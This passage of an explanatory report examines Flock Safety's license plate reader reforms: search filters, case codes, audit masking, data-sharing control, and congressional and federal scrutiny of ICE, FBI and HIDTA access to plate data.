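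The ACLU replied that this was not new and that a menu just gives police a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, accurate or not. An officer who is willing to lie can still get past the new filter, but it is harder to evade than the old one. The keyword filter lets through anything without a banned word, so an officer can type "investigation," which is vague but not false. If a city allows only certain offenses, the same officer has to claim to be looking for something specific, such as a stolen car. A supervisor can check that claim against the case file, and some officers won't want to take the risk.

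Flock also announced several rules for all its police customers:

- **Case codes:** The rule requiring them by the end of 2026 exempts emergencies, but the software will flag those searches for review.
- **Audit Assistance:** By the same deadline, every department must use this tool, which flags unusual search activity to an administrator. More than a third of customers had already adopted it by August.
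- **Lockouts:** The software will suspend a user whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator has reviewed it.
- **Multi-factor authentication:** Every login has required it since the start of August.

Langley had come to agree with critics about case numbers. "They're right. I think it should be required," he said, according to EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026). EFF wants police to get a warrant before searching past plate data, and asked what would stop Flock from reversing its reforms.

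A case code makes a search easier to check afterwards, but Langley did not say whether the software would verify that the case exists. Even if it does, a department that wants to help ICE could open a case for the request and enter its number.

Audit Assistance is similarly limited, as it is better suited to catching an officer who looks up a former partner's car fifty times than one who runs a single search for an ICE agent. If the department allows searches for ICE, its administrator has no reason to object. No independent estimate exists of how much misuse the tool catches. The ACLU noted that it could catch 95% of the officers misusing the system or 5%.

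### Which routes each change affected

In the table, "narrowed" means a change blocks some searches or makes access harder. Searches by local police include those that officers run at ICE's request and those by deputised officers and task-force members.

| Change | Federal trial accounts | Lookups by federal accounts | Searches by local police | Federal use of police logins | Hot-list alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
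| Keyword filters (from June 2025) | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched |
| End of federal trials (August 2025) | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Federal label and removal from lookups (August 2025) | Narrowed | Closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Keyword filters for any agency (November 2025) | Already closed | Already closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched |
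| Required offense type (December 2025) | Already closed | Already closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Masked audit fields (December 2025) | Already closed | Already closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Switch for federal sharing (January 2026) | Already closed | Already closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Multi-factor authentication (August 2026) | Already closed | Already closed | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched |
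| Offense filters for sharing (announced August 2026) | Already closed | Already closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched |
| Case codes, Audit Assistance and lockouts (announced August 2026) | Already closed | Already closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched |

"Closed" depends on Flock keeping its current policy, since the company could offer new federal trials or let federal accounts back into the lookups.

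Local police were still running immigration searches after most of the changes. On Florida's Treasure Coast, north of Palm Beach, such searches rose from zero in early 2025 to 216 in the first three months of 2026, according to Ban the Cams' *Florida police ramp up use of Flock license plate readers for ICE* (2026), an activist summary of local reporting. These figures cover only one region, and some of the increase could reflect clearer labels, since by then officers had to choose an offense type. Florida wants its police to help ICE, and Flock's filters do not block immigration searches there unless a department turns them on.

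None of the changes affected hot-list alerts, which don't depend on a search.

### What masking removes from the audits

In December 2025, Flock also began masking "sensitive fields" in the Network Audit, the log of outside agencies' searches. The company says this protects officers and active investigations when someone obtains a log through a public records request. Its public timeline does not list the masked fields.

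Before the masking tools were ready, Flock suggested that customers consider moving temporarily from national to statewide lookup if that better suited their legal advice and "operational risk posture." Flock evidently considered the public exposure of searches serious enough to suggest that customers leave the national pool, one of its main attractions. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search* called this an admission that the system could not survive public scrutiny, which goes too far, because a police department can have good reasons not to publish its searches.

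Releasing the logs unmasked is risky because a suspect who finds their own plate learns that police are looking for them, and perhaps which officer is. The logs can also expose people whom police looked up by mistake or because they were witnesses.

But most of what the public knows about ICE's access comes from the same logs. 404 Media could report on searches for ICE because the reasons in Danville's log were readable. Most counts of immigration searches need only the agency, time and reason, so Flock could mask plates and officers' names without preventing such counts. Names do help other investigations, such as one in Atlanta, where a name in the log led reporters to a likely ATF employee who was using a police login.

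In January 2026, a month after Flock said masking had begun, Ball State's log still showed which agencies had searched and their immigration-related reasons. Those details were enough to identify the searches by Florida's wildlife police.

Flock's description mentions only Network Audits, so the Organization Audit, a department's log of its own users' searches, may still contain the full details. But relying on it would make research much slower. One Network Audit from a small Illinois city showed searches by police around the country. To find the same searches without it, reporters would have to request the Organization Audit of each department that ran them, and departments that help ICE may be reluctant to release theirs.

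### Flock's claim that customers decide

Flock's main answer to its critics is that customers own their data and decide who can see it. Flock says that if a community chooses to work with a federal agency, the company "has no ability to change that decision." Wyden quoted its chief communications officer as saying that "it is not Flock's job to police the police."

The argument for this is reasonable, since Texas and Florida have chosen to help ICE and many people would object to a private company overruling elected officials. But a shared search involves two customers, the department that runs it and the city that owns the cameras, and they may want opposite things. The city has local control only if it can limit what the other department does with its data. Of Flock's changes, the offense filters come closest to allowing that without making the city stop sharing altogether.

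Flock can also impose rules on its customers. It tells California agencies that they can no longer share data outside the state, even deliberately, and it is making case codes mandatory everywhere. So it could require stricter limits on immigration searches, though departments in some states might leave for a competitor.

Flock has shared an agency's data without the agency choosing it at least once. In June 2025, the company told San Diego officials that it had mistakenly made their police department's data available to other California departments. It blamed a "miscommunication on implementation" and said it had corrected the setting. That November, Flock's communications director, Holly Beilin, told NPR that the company had never opted an agency into sharing that the agency had not chosen. NPR's *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025) later added a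 correction about the San Diego case.

That mistake did not open San Diego's data to ICE, but it makes Mountain View's similar complaint more believable. Flock Safety's *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* says the company has since begun recording changes to sharing settings. The records should make future disputes easier to settle, but they can't show who changed a setting in 2024.

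Atlanta's contract has a clause, similar to one in Flock's standard agreement, that lets the company share data with law enforcement, including federal agencies, even if the police have used the software to limit access. *Atlanta surveillance is more vast than you think* (2026), an opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, described the clause after its authors obtained the contract through a records request.

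In August 2026, Langley conceded that some contract language had "confused the public" and promised a plain-English explanation. If a contract lets Flock share the data, the city would still need to change the contract to remove that right.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation into Flock on August 26, 2026. He asked the company for documents by September 8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he wanted a list of all known or suspected misuse since 2021, along with Flock's contracts with local governments and its policies on police access.

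Hawley's letter, published by his office, focuses on officers' misuse for personal reasons, wrong alerts and the possible sale of data, and does not mention ICE. A full list of misuse could still reveal more cases of federal agents using police passwords. Flock does not have to comply unless Hawley gets a subpoena, which would need the agreement of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership. Flock does not appear to have published a reply.

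On September 3, Sen. Josh Hawley extended the investigation to Motorola, Verkada and Axon, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026). *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* (Robles, 2026) reported that later that month he criticized plate-reader companies for relying on customers to police themselves. Wyden, a senator from the other party, has made a similar complaint.

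Democrats have asked more directly about immigration enforcement. *Sen. Schiff questions Flock Safety over ICE access to license plate reader* (Coffey, 2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff of California questioned Flock about ICE's access in September. Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine of Virginia asked the DHS inspector general to investigate the surveillance technologies ICE and CBP use, including Flock, according to 404 Media's *Senators Push for Answers on ICE's Surveillance Shopping Spree*. An inspector general could look for emails in which agents asked police to run searches. Those emails would be much better evidence than the reasons officers typed.

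On October 23, Representatives Brittany Pettersen and Raja Krishnamoorthi announced the letter that about three dozen politicians had sent to ICE's acting director, David Venturella. Their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, cites an investigation that found more than 4,000 searches of Flock data. That number is probably 404 Media's count from Danville, which was almost a year and a half old by then.

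The letter is still useful because it addresses the question to ICE, which should know more than Flock about what its agents requested. ICE does not appear to have answered publicly by early December.

### The FBI's plan and a federal drug program

The FBI, which is not part of DHS, plans to get direct access to plate readers nationwide. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, warned the bureau that this would risk "substantial abuses of Americans' data" (Wu, 2026, *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers*). The FBI has given no public reply that makes clear how it intends to use the data.

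Under Flock's current rules, an FBI account could search only the cameras of customers that had agreed to share with it one-to-one. Police departments could also refuse by using the January 2026 switch. To get nationwide access through Flock, the FBI would need either a huge number of separate agreements or a change in the rules. It could also buy access from another company. If the FBI got nationwide access, ICE agents might be able to ask it for searches as they now ask local police, but there is no evidence yet of such an arrangement.

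Another federal program, High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA), is part of the White House's drug policy office. It already has agreements with cities and towns that bring plate data from Flock, Axon and Motorola cameras into federal databases, according to Koebler (2026), in *Following 404 Media Investigation, Senator Demands Info About White House's License Plate*.

A search of those databases would not have to go through Flock, so the company's filters and case-code rules would not apply to it. Deleting a record from Flock after seven days would not necessarily delete the federal copy. Koebler does not name ICE or DHS among the database's users, so this further route is possible but unconfirmed.

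In October 2026, Wyden asked the drug policy office to publish a privacy review of the program, completed in 2024 by the nonprofit contractor MITRE. The office had previously refused to give the review to his staff.
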